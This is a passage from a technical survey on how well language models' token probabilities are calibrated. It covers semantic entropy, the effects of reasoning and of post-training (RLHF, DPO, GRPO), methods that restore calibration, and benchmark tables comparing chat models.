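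The theorem implies that calibrated models make errors, but not that their probabilities conceal those errors. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates, about 0.3% each, and a probability that low is a strong warning that the answer may be wrong. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, as if it had such a spread. Hidden errors must have some further cause, and several possible causes come from the way sentences are built.

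### One answer, many wordings

A model assigns probabilities to strings, and several strings can express the same answer. These strings compete for probability, an effect that *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) named and illustrated with "computer" and "PC". Because probabilities add up to 1, any probability assigned to "PC" is unavailable to "computer", and neither string's probability is the model's total probability for the answer.

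A language model splits an answer's probability among the different ways of wording it, so the probability of any one wording understates the probability of the answer. This need not change which answer ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for multiple-choice questions scored by string probability. If the total probability of all strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, other wordings can't have changed the choice.

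The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings $s$ with the same meaning $c$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the capital of France. A model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second had been "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. They call this second figure semantic entropy:

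$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

A model can produce too many strings to list, so in practice one samples several answers and groups them. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other, given the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used ten samples per question. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy, which is the entropy over these groups, had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the ungrouped strings.

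They also tested a discrete version that ignores logprobs and takes each group's share of the samples as its probability. It performed about as well, so the method can still be used with the many providers that return no logprobs. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten samples were G12C and three were G12D, the discrete semantic entropy would be 0.61. If all ten were G12D, it would be zero, so semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

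The grouping can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The procedure put these answers in separate groups and so indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any.

### When calibration over meanings emerges

Base models are often calibrated about the meanings of their answers, even though next-token training doesn't explicitly involve meanings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that extends the relabelling argument from single predictions to whole answers. They define a model's confidence on a question as the probability of its most likely meaning, summed over wordings. If the model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of every wording of the favoured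 answer would reduce the log loss. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when no such reweighting reduces the loss.

However, a model writes token by token, so it would have to begin the reweighting at the first token. This requires an internal estimate of how likely each final answer is before the model writes any of it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that base models will be calibrated on questions where the model can estimate its own distribution of answers in advance, even if it can't identify the correct one. The links from the theorem to real training rest partly on proofs of weaker statements, so much of the support for this prediction has to come from experiments.

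There were more than 650 of these, on trivia and mathematics questions, with 50 sampled answers per question. Nearly all base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On mathematics problems they lost this calibration when they reasoned in writing first, because the final answer then depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken. The base models tended to be underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples.

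The team also tested the mechanism directly by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions the add-on predicted well tended to be calibrated.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, seem to contradict the finding on reasoning. They collected 685,000 long answers, mostly to science questions, and found that agreement among sampled final answers stayed well calibrated through many steps of reasoning. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. One of their main comparisons uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be almost perfect even when confidence is consistently too low. They also had models judge each multiple-choice option separately as right or wrong, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues used open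 questions.

The calibrated quantity is a frequency over many possible answers, whereas the logprob of one response is the log of the probability of one wording, reached by one line of reasoning. Summing the probabilities of all wordings of an answer gives the probability that the model will give that answer, not that the answer is correct. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes these two probabilities and uses a separate calibration sample to estimate the second from the first.

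### Tokens that follow a mistake

Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including any errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are too hard to settle in one token, such as whether 9,677 is prime. Both models still began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified the answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, on the grounds that it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9,685). In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when shown them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

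The experiment didn't record log-probabilities, so it bears on them only indirectly. But once the model has written "No", a factorisation usually follows, so its tokens can be highly probable even if the factorisation is wrong. Any doubt about the answer would show in the probability of the first token, and a fifty-token explanation after it would still look confident.

Reasoning before answering keeps a model from committing to an answer in its first token, but it creates a different problem at the end. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) located the earliest step at which each of five reasoning models had reached its eventual answer, and found that between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. By the time the model writes its final answer, that answer is usually already in the text, and the model can easily copy it whether or not it is right.

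Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested how reasoning before answering affects the probabilities seven models give their answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen letter in every model, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it fell slightly because reasoning also made them more accurate. On questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, ECE rose for all seven models.

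*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested why reasoning can make an answer's probability a worse guide to whether the answer is correct. The experiment used models that answer questions about images, and scored how well the probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. On 3,900 questions whose answer appeared in the model's reasoning, the answer's sequence probability scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. The researchers then blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. This raised the score to 0.475, while blanking out as many random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The difference suggests that most of the drop occurred because the model could copy the answer from its reasoning.

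Answer probabilities can still carry some information after a model reasons. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all their probability on one letter after reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept it spread over several letters and stayed fairly well calibrated. This exception may be narrow, since in the image experiments a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.011 on mathematics questions, compared with 0.432 for the version that answered directly.

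### Where the inference holds

A multiple-choice question with lettered options removes most of these obstacles. The answer is a single token, so it can't be worded in different ways, and a model that answers immediately has no earlier mistake or conclusion to build on. The text before the answer also resembles an exam paper with its answers filled in, where the next token is usually the correct letter, so the likely answer is usually the true one.

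Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found good calibration under these conditions in base models of up to 52 billion parameters, over a wide range of subjects. Larger models were better calibrated, and so were models that saw a few solved examples first. The model has to see the options before it answers. Otherwise, they point out, its probability is split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Even replacing one option with "none of the above" noticeably worsened both accuracy and calibration.

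Agents sometimes choose between labelled options, such as four tools, but most of what they write is free-form text, such as search queries, code and messages.

### Turning many logprobs into one score

For longer outputs, everything depends on how one combines the tokens. Write $\ell_t = \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the logprob of token $t$, $m$ for the number of tokens, and $H_t$ for the entropy of the model's distribution at position $t$. The common logprob scores are:

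| Score | Formula | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t \ell_t$ | Every token, and so also length |
| Length-normalised mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_t \ell_t$ | The typical token |
| Minimum | $\min_t \ell_t$ | The least likely token only |
| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_t H_t$ | The spread of alternatives, whichever token the system chose |
| Semantic entropy | $-\sum_c p(c \mid x)\ln p(c \mid x)$ | Disagreement in meaning between sampled answers |

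Higher mean entropy or semantic entropy indicates less confidence, but only semantic entropy takes account of meaning. Mean entropy takes little compute and needs only one response. However, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that it is based entirely on tokens, so a choice between synonyms raises it as much as a choice between facts.

Researchers often divide an answer's log-probability by its length, but *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this an ad hoc solution, and Kuhn and colleagues found little theoretical justification for it. They interpret it as assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That assumption is sometimes false, since a reply to a trivia question may be long because the model is padding a guess.

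The mean can also bury a single doubtful token. Take an output of 200 tokens in which 199 have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.20. Its geometric mean is

$$\left(0.99^{199} \times 0.20\right)^{1/200} \approx 0.982$$

A second output, with all 200 tokens at 0.98, has a geometric mean of 0.980. The first output ranks higher despite its one token at 0.20, and would still rank higher if that token's probability were anything above about 0.13. A single improbable token lowers the mean less in a longer output. The mean is 0.844 when the 0.20 token appears with nine tokens at 0.99, and 0.989 when it appears with 1,999 of them.

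Other scores treat the two 200-token outputs as follows.

| Score, as a probability | One token at 0.20, the rest at 0.99 | All tokens at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence (from the sum) | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Geometric mean | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Average of the lowest 10% of tokens | 0.951 | 0.980 |

The sum agrees with the mean here because the lengths are equal. The minimum reverses the order because it uses only the least likely token. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on checking generated code, explains that a single low-confidence token may indicate an unreliable output. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compromises by averaging only the least likely tokens, since most tokens in a chain of reasoning are generic. That paper ranks models by the quality of their reasoning, and the choice hardly mattered for this purpose, as rankings based on the full mean logprob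 correlated with its own at 0.983.

Ranking by the mean isn't obviously a mistake, either. If each probability were the chance that a token is right, the first output would contain 2.8 wrong tokens on average and the second 4. The first looks worse only if the token at 0.20 is a digit in an account number while the small uncertainties in the second output are about phrasing. If the token at 0.20 is the opening word of a polite sentence, the minimum gives a false alarm, and longer outputs have more chances of one. A weighted average can account for such differences. TokenSAR, described in the paper on evaluation pitfalls, weights each token by how much removing it changes the meaning of the output.

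## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change calibration

Much of the evidence for calibrated probabilities comes from base models, but chatbots and agents run on models that have gone through post-training, which usually has two stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and replies, still with log loss. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Reasoning models are also trained with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the final answer.

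Post-trained models are often overconfident. Researchers disagree about which stage does the damage, and about how much of it a simple correction can undo.

### Measurements before and after

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models on lettered multiple-choice questions and also asked them to judge whether a single proposed answer was true or false. The largest model was also well calibrated on the true/false task, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. When it judged its own answers without solved examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "True" usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples improved the calibration.

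Base models can be well calibrated on a task without being good at it. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Expected calibration error (ECE) for next-token prediction was below 0.1 at every size. In one model tracked through pretraining, ECE settled at a low level early, while accuracy kept rising.

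As a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model that had gone through RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. For a choice between two options, that temperature turns a confidence of 0.95 into

$$\frac{0.95^{1/2.5}}{0.95^{1/2.5} + 0.05^{1/2.5}} = \frac{0.980}{0.980 + 0.302} \approx 0.76$$

The temperature correction leaves the preferred answer unchanged, so in this case RLHF had mostly distorted the scale of the probabilities. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

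OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes reliability diagrams for the same part of MMLU before and after post-training, and ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The diagrams include the probabilities of all four options, so the change in ECE is smaller than it would be for the chosen answers alone. The four probabilities add up to 1, so if the chosen options get $g$ too much, the other three together get $g$ too little, and the average error per option is about $g/2$. An ECE of 0.074 therefore suggests that GPT-4 was overconfident in its chosen answers by roughly 15 percentage points. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse.

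*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found the same pattern in an open model, Llama 2 70B. RLHF generally raised the ECE of the model's log-probabilities on questions about trivia, science and misconceptions. It also generally lowered a score for how accurate the model is when it skips the questions it is least confident about. That score also depends on overall accuracy, so the drop is only weak evidence that the model's confidence got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

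Many chat models return no logprobs, so Tian and colleagues estimated confidence by sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one appeared. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TruthfulQA, fitting a temperature reduced ECE only from 0.405 to 0.361. Temperature scaling is at a disadvantage here compared with the test on logprobs, because when all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 100% and no temperature can lower it.

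Stated confidence was often better calibrated than these estimates. ChatGPT's ECE on trivia fell from 0.140 to 0.068 when it wrote a probability next to its answer. Llama 2 70B Chat's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.071, but its score for skipping doubtful questions worsened from 0.865 to 0.793.

### Which stage does the damage

Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF separately and attributed the harm to calibration to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model, on either Alpaca, a set of requests and replies generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. Alpaca harmed calibration more. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data.

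Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, support the first half of this result. They compared open models on MMLU with and without instruction tuning, and the tuned versions were visibly overconfident whichever dataset they were tuned on.

Nakkiran and colleagues reached a different conclusion after comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with only instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

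| Comparison | Starting model | Training added | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Base model | RLHF | Much worse, largely repaired by one temperature |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Base GPT-4 | All post-training | ECE up from 0.007 to 0.074 |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | All post-training | Generally worse |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Instruction tuning | Generally worse |
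| Zhu and colleagues | Alpaca-tuned LLaMA 7B | RLHF | Little change |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Mistral 7B | DPO | Much worse |

Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. The GPT-4 and Llama comparisons cover all of post-training, so they can't show which stage worsened calibration. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model whose calibration had already been worsened by instruction tuning, so it had less left to lose. They also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA nearly stopped the decline in calibration, with ECE worsening by only about 0.001 as training went on. Their RLHF run may therefore have changed the model too little to reproduce the effect of RLHF on a commercial model.

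Instruction tuning harms calibration even though it uses log loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities. Log loss favours calibration on the training data, and that data can be narrow. Alpaca's 52,000 examples came from 175 seed tasks, and many of the examples are similar. Calibration worsened with nearly every further pass through the data. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass but became worse later, which suggests overfitting.

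The chat format may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A comparison that gives the base model a plain prompt and the tuned model a chat prompt would therefore measure the effect of the format as well as the effect of the training.

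It seems most plausible that instruction tuning can cause overconfidence when the data is narrow and the model makes repeated passes over it, and that reinforcement learning can do so when optimization is strong.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, typically the instruction-tuned one. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective in this form, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ a constant:

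$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models agree, and a larger $\beta$ makes it count for more relative to the reward. The best possible model multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

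$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula turns the objective into $\ln Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

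On questions with two possible answers, a reference model might give its top answer a probability of 70% and be right 70% of the time, with nothing in the questions to distinguish the cases where it is wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the top answer scores 0.7 on average and the other answer 0.3. Giving the top answer a probability of $q$ therefore has an expected reward of $0.3 + 0.4q$. Log loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, but this reward is highest at $q = 1$. With a KL penalty, the optimal $q$ is 78% for $\beta = 1$, 89% for $\beta = 1/3$ and 99% for $\beta = 0.1$, although the top answer is still right only 70% of the time.

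The same calculation suggests why rescaling with a single temperature can correct much of the miscalibration. The following table uses $\beta = 1/3$ and assumes that the reference model is perfectly calibrated.

| Before training (and share correct) | After training | After training, at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

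In this example the reward gap grows with the model's initial confidence, so training multiplies the log-odds by a similar factor throughout, and a higher temperature shrinks them back. Raising the temperature works less well if the reward depends on something else, such as tone. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right, but one earns 1 more in reward because of its tone. With $\beta = 1/3$, training raises that answer's probability from 50% to 95%, and a temperature of 2.5 lowers it only to 77%.

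The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training can depart from it. Random rewards favour no answer on average, so the formula predicts that training on them will change nothing. When Clay and colleagues trained models on random rewards with a broad mix of prompts, the models' outputs became more varied and their abilities degraded. With a narrow set of mathematics prompts, random rewards could reinforce answers that a model already favoured.

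### Models trained on checkable answers

Verifiable rewards give a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer. They also score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Many developers omit the KL penalty when training on these rewards, which removes the main limit on sharpening of the model's output distribution.

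Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more probable. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore can't correct errors that the model makes every time.

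Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Average confidence on problems from the AIME 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. The upward trend in confidence is more informative than the exact values, because it is unclear how they were calculated. The paper's formula defines confidence as the probability of the whole response, but 0.88 would be implausibly high for a long solution, so the figures may be averages per token or cover only the final answer.

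Without a term that encourages variety, any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so the best policy can put all its probability on one correct response or spread it over several. Ma and colleagues also argue that it must put all its probability on one, which is too strong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the weaker claim that training for expected reward can, in practice, produce models that put much of their probability on single outputs.

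Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, looked at the token that gives a model's final choice. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples, either with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning using log loss on the correct choice. The table shows their results for the smallest and largest models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The last row is their version of GRPO, modified to improve calibration.

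| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| GRPO with a calibration loss | 73.7% | 0.160 | 82.4% | 0.106 |

GRPO lowered ECE only because accuracy rose. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the 1.7B model, that sum was 97.4% before GRPO and 98.1% after. The starting models appear to be the released versions of Qwen3, which were already post-trained. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO did not correct existing overconfidence, but provides little evidence about how that overconfidence arose.

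The supervised fine-tuned models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Reasoning alone can raise the probability of the final answer. Yaldiz and colleagues showed this by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. The researchers also sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and at least 94% of the final choices had a probability above 0.99. GRPO would therefore have had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce, even if its reward had favoured them.

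### Training that restores calibration

If training with log loss produces calibration and training on rewards erodes it, more training with log loss should help. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried this on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attribute the loss of calibration to "preference collapse", in which a model favors one answer more strongly than people do. For example, if 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the model may give A nearly all the probability. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to predict the letter of the correct answer on 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

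| Model | ECE before | With temperature scaling | With calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

After fine-tuning, accuracy rose slightly in all four models, and the quality of their chat responses stayed about the same. Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling is less certain than the table suggests. The table covers only the chosen answer, and averaged over all four options, temperature scaling's error was lower for every model. On questions from a test that neither method had used for fitting, fine-tuning was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna.

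Xiao and colleagues also chose the four models for their poor calibration, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They found that Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated. When they trained a model on calibration error alone, it ended up guessing at random, with an ECE near 0 and an accuracy of 25%.

Another option is to prevent some of the damage during instruction tuning with label smoothing, which changes the training target so that the correct token gets slightly less than 100% and the other tokens share the rest. Huang and colleagues found that it reduced calibration error on MMLU with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped less with models that had already been through preference training. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, it lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.195 to 0.190, but OLMo's from 0.156 to 0.101.

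Yaldiz and colleagues used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train the reasoning, but a separate log loss to train the token that states the final choice. The target for that token is 100% if the choice is correct and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. This cut the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA by about a third without reducing its accuracy, but the 4B model's accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with plain GRPO.

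The method can't remove all overconfidence, because its targets are too high on average. If a group of similar choices is right with probability $a$ and each question has $k$ options, the average target is $a + (1-a)/k$. With four options and 70% accuracy, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 77.5%. The researchers chose these targets so that a wrong choice would remain the most probable token and still match the reasoning before it.

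van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, used no correct answers at all. For each question, their method generates ten responses and computes the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the answer. It ranks the responses by the average gap and trains the model to prefer the more confident ones.

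Rewarding confidence seems unlikely to fix overconfidence, and the results support this. The biggest success was Gemma 2 2B on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, where ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051. But the model was already right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of the original error. The rest was underconfidence, which more confidence reduces. Qwen 2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.429 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Training raised its accuracy by five points, which should have lowered an overconfident model's ECE by about 0.05 if its confidence had stayed the same. ECE fell by only 0.009. A variant that used DPO worsened calibration in several tests.

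Other methods train stated confidence and leave the logprobs alone. Damani and colleagues have the model write a probability $q$ after its answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, an answer that is correct with probability $p$ earns the most at $q = p$. The expected reward there is $p^2$, so better answers still earn more.

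Ma and colleagues found that this combined reward lowered accuracy compared with plain GRPO. They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Training for accuracy makes correct answers more probable, and these tend to be the confident ones, so average confidence rises when calibration requires it to fall. However, their proof holds the accuracy target fixed, and rising accuracy also narrows an overconfident model's calibration gap. Their method applies separate rewards to the reasoning and to the stated probability. Over five mathematics tests, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had an average ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the model before training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that training on sampled confidence reports also adds noise to the training signal.

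*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that agreement among its sampled answers indicates correctness. A correct answer earns extra reward for matching the other samples, and a wrong answer earns extra reward for differing from them. This works when correct answers cluster and wrong ones scatter, but a popular misconception can make wrong answers cluster too.

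## How calibration varies across models and kinds of question

Post-trained models tend to be overconfident, but the degree varies widely. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) compared 15 chat models (13 open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on multiple-choice questions. All 15 were miscalibrated, but nearly all assigned higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

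### Fifteen chat models on multiple choice

The 21,407 questions, each in two phrasings, came from five sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (working out whom a pronoun refers to). The instruction was to answer with a letter and no explanation, and a reply was correct if the letter matched the key. The score was the probability of the letter's token.

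The researchers computed expected calibration error (ECE) for each dataset, using ten bins with equal numbers of answers. They then averaged across datasets, so small datasets counted as much as large ones. The last two columns of the table come from a test in which models could decline to answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Score, always answering | Score, with abstention |
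|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 | 59.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.115 | 0.638 | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.298 | 0.602 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.255 | 0.597 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.125 | 0.727 | −11.5 | 18.0 |
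| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 0.225 | 0.713 | −24.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.693 | −25.7 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 | −31.0 | −5.0 |
| Yi 6B | 53.0% | 0.195 | 0.666 | −41.0 | 6.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 43.8% | 0.151 | 0.593 | −68.5 | −1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.322 | 0.569 | −79.0 | −1.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 | −111.8 | −5.7 |

Most of the miscalibration was overconfidence. Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 even when they were right only 60% of the time. But overconfidence can't explain all of GPT-4o's calibration error, because adding that error (16.7 points) to its accuracy (86.6%) would give an average confidence above 100%. Either some of its answers were underconfident, or tied confidence values near the top of the range made the bins unequal.

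AUROC differed from chance at a significance level of 0.0001 in 132 of the 150 combinations of model, dataset and phrasing. More accurate models discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers, with a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with calibration error (−0.07). Plaut and colleagues therefore expect discrimination, but not calibration, to improve as models get better.

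The conclusion about calibration is weaker than the one about discrimination. With 15 models, the correlation of −0.07 between accuracy and calibration error is compatible with anything from about −0.56 to 0.46. It also depends heavily on the two Falcon models. Falcon 7B has the lowest calibration error in the table because its confidence was low and its accuracy was no better than guessing. Without the Falcons, the correlation is −0.56, while the one between accuracy and AUROC is still 0.73. Dropping models after seeing the results proves little, but the data don't rule out that better models are better calibrated.

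Models with similar accuracy and AUROC can differ widely in calibration. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B differ by about two points on both measures, but the newer model's calibration error is less than half as large.

In the abstention test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and declining to answer earned nothing. If the probabilities were calibrated, a model should answer whenever the probability of its answer exceeds two thirds. They weren't, so the researchers chose a threshold for each model using 20 labelled questions. Every model's score rose. Among the models that started above zero, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained the most, by declining 46% of the questions. Gains from a negative start mean less, since a model that declines everything scores zero. Llama 2 7B, for example, gained 77 points per 100 questions by declining 98% of them.

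Twenty questions is a small sample for setting a threshold. If the threshold had been set using half of all the questions, GPT-4o would have scored 66.1 instead of 61.4. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only 1 point, abstaining hardly helped the stronger models.

AUROC averaged between 0.67 and 0.72 on four of the datasets but only 0.58 on WinoGrande. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences caused this, and they argue that the dataset isn't harder in general because average accuracy, at 59%, was similar to the others. But guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande's two-option questions, and five of the models scored below 52%. If a model is guessing, its confidence can't show which answers are right. GPT-4o, which answered 82% of the questions correctly, had an AUROC of 0.78 on WinoGrande.

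### Medical exams and content moderation

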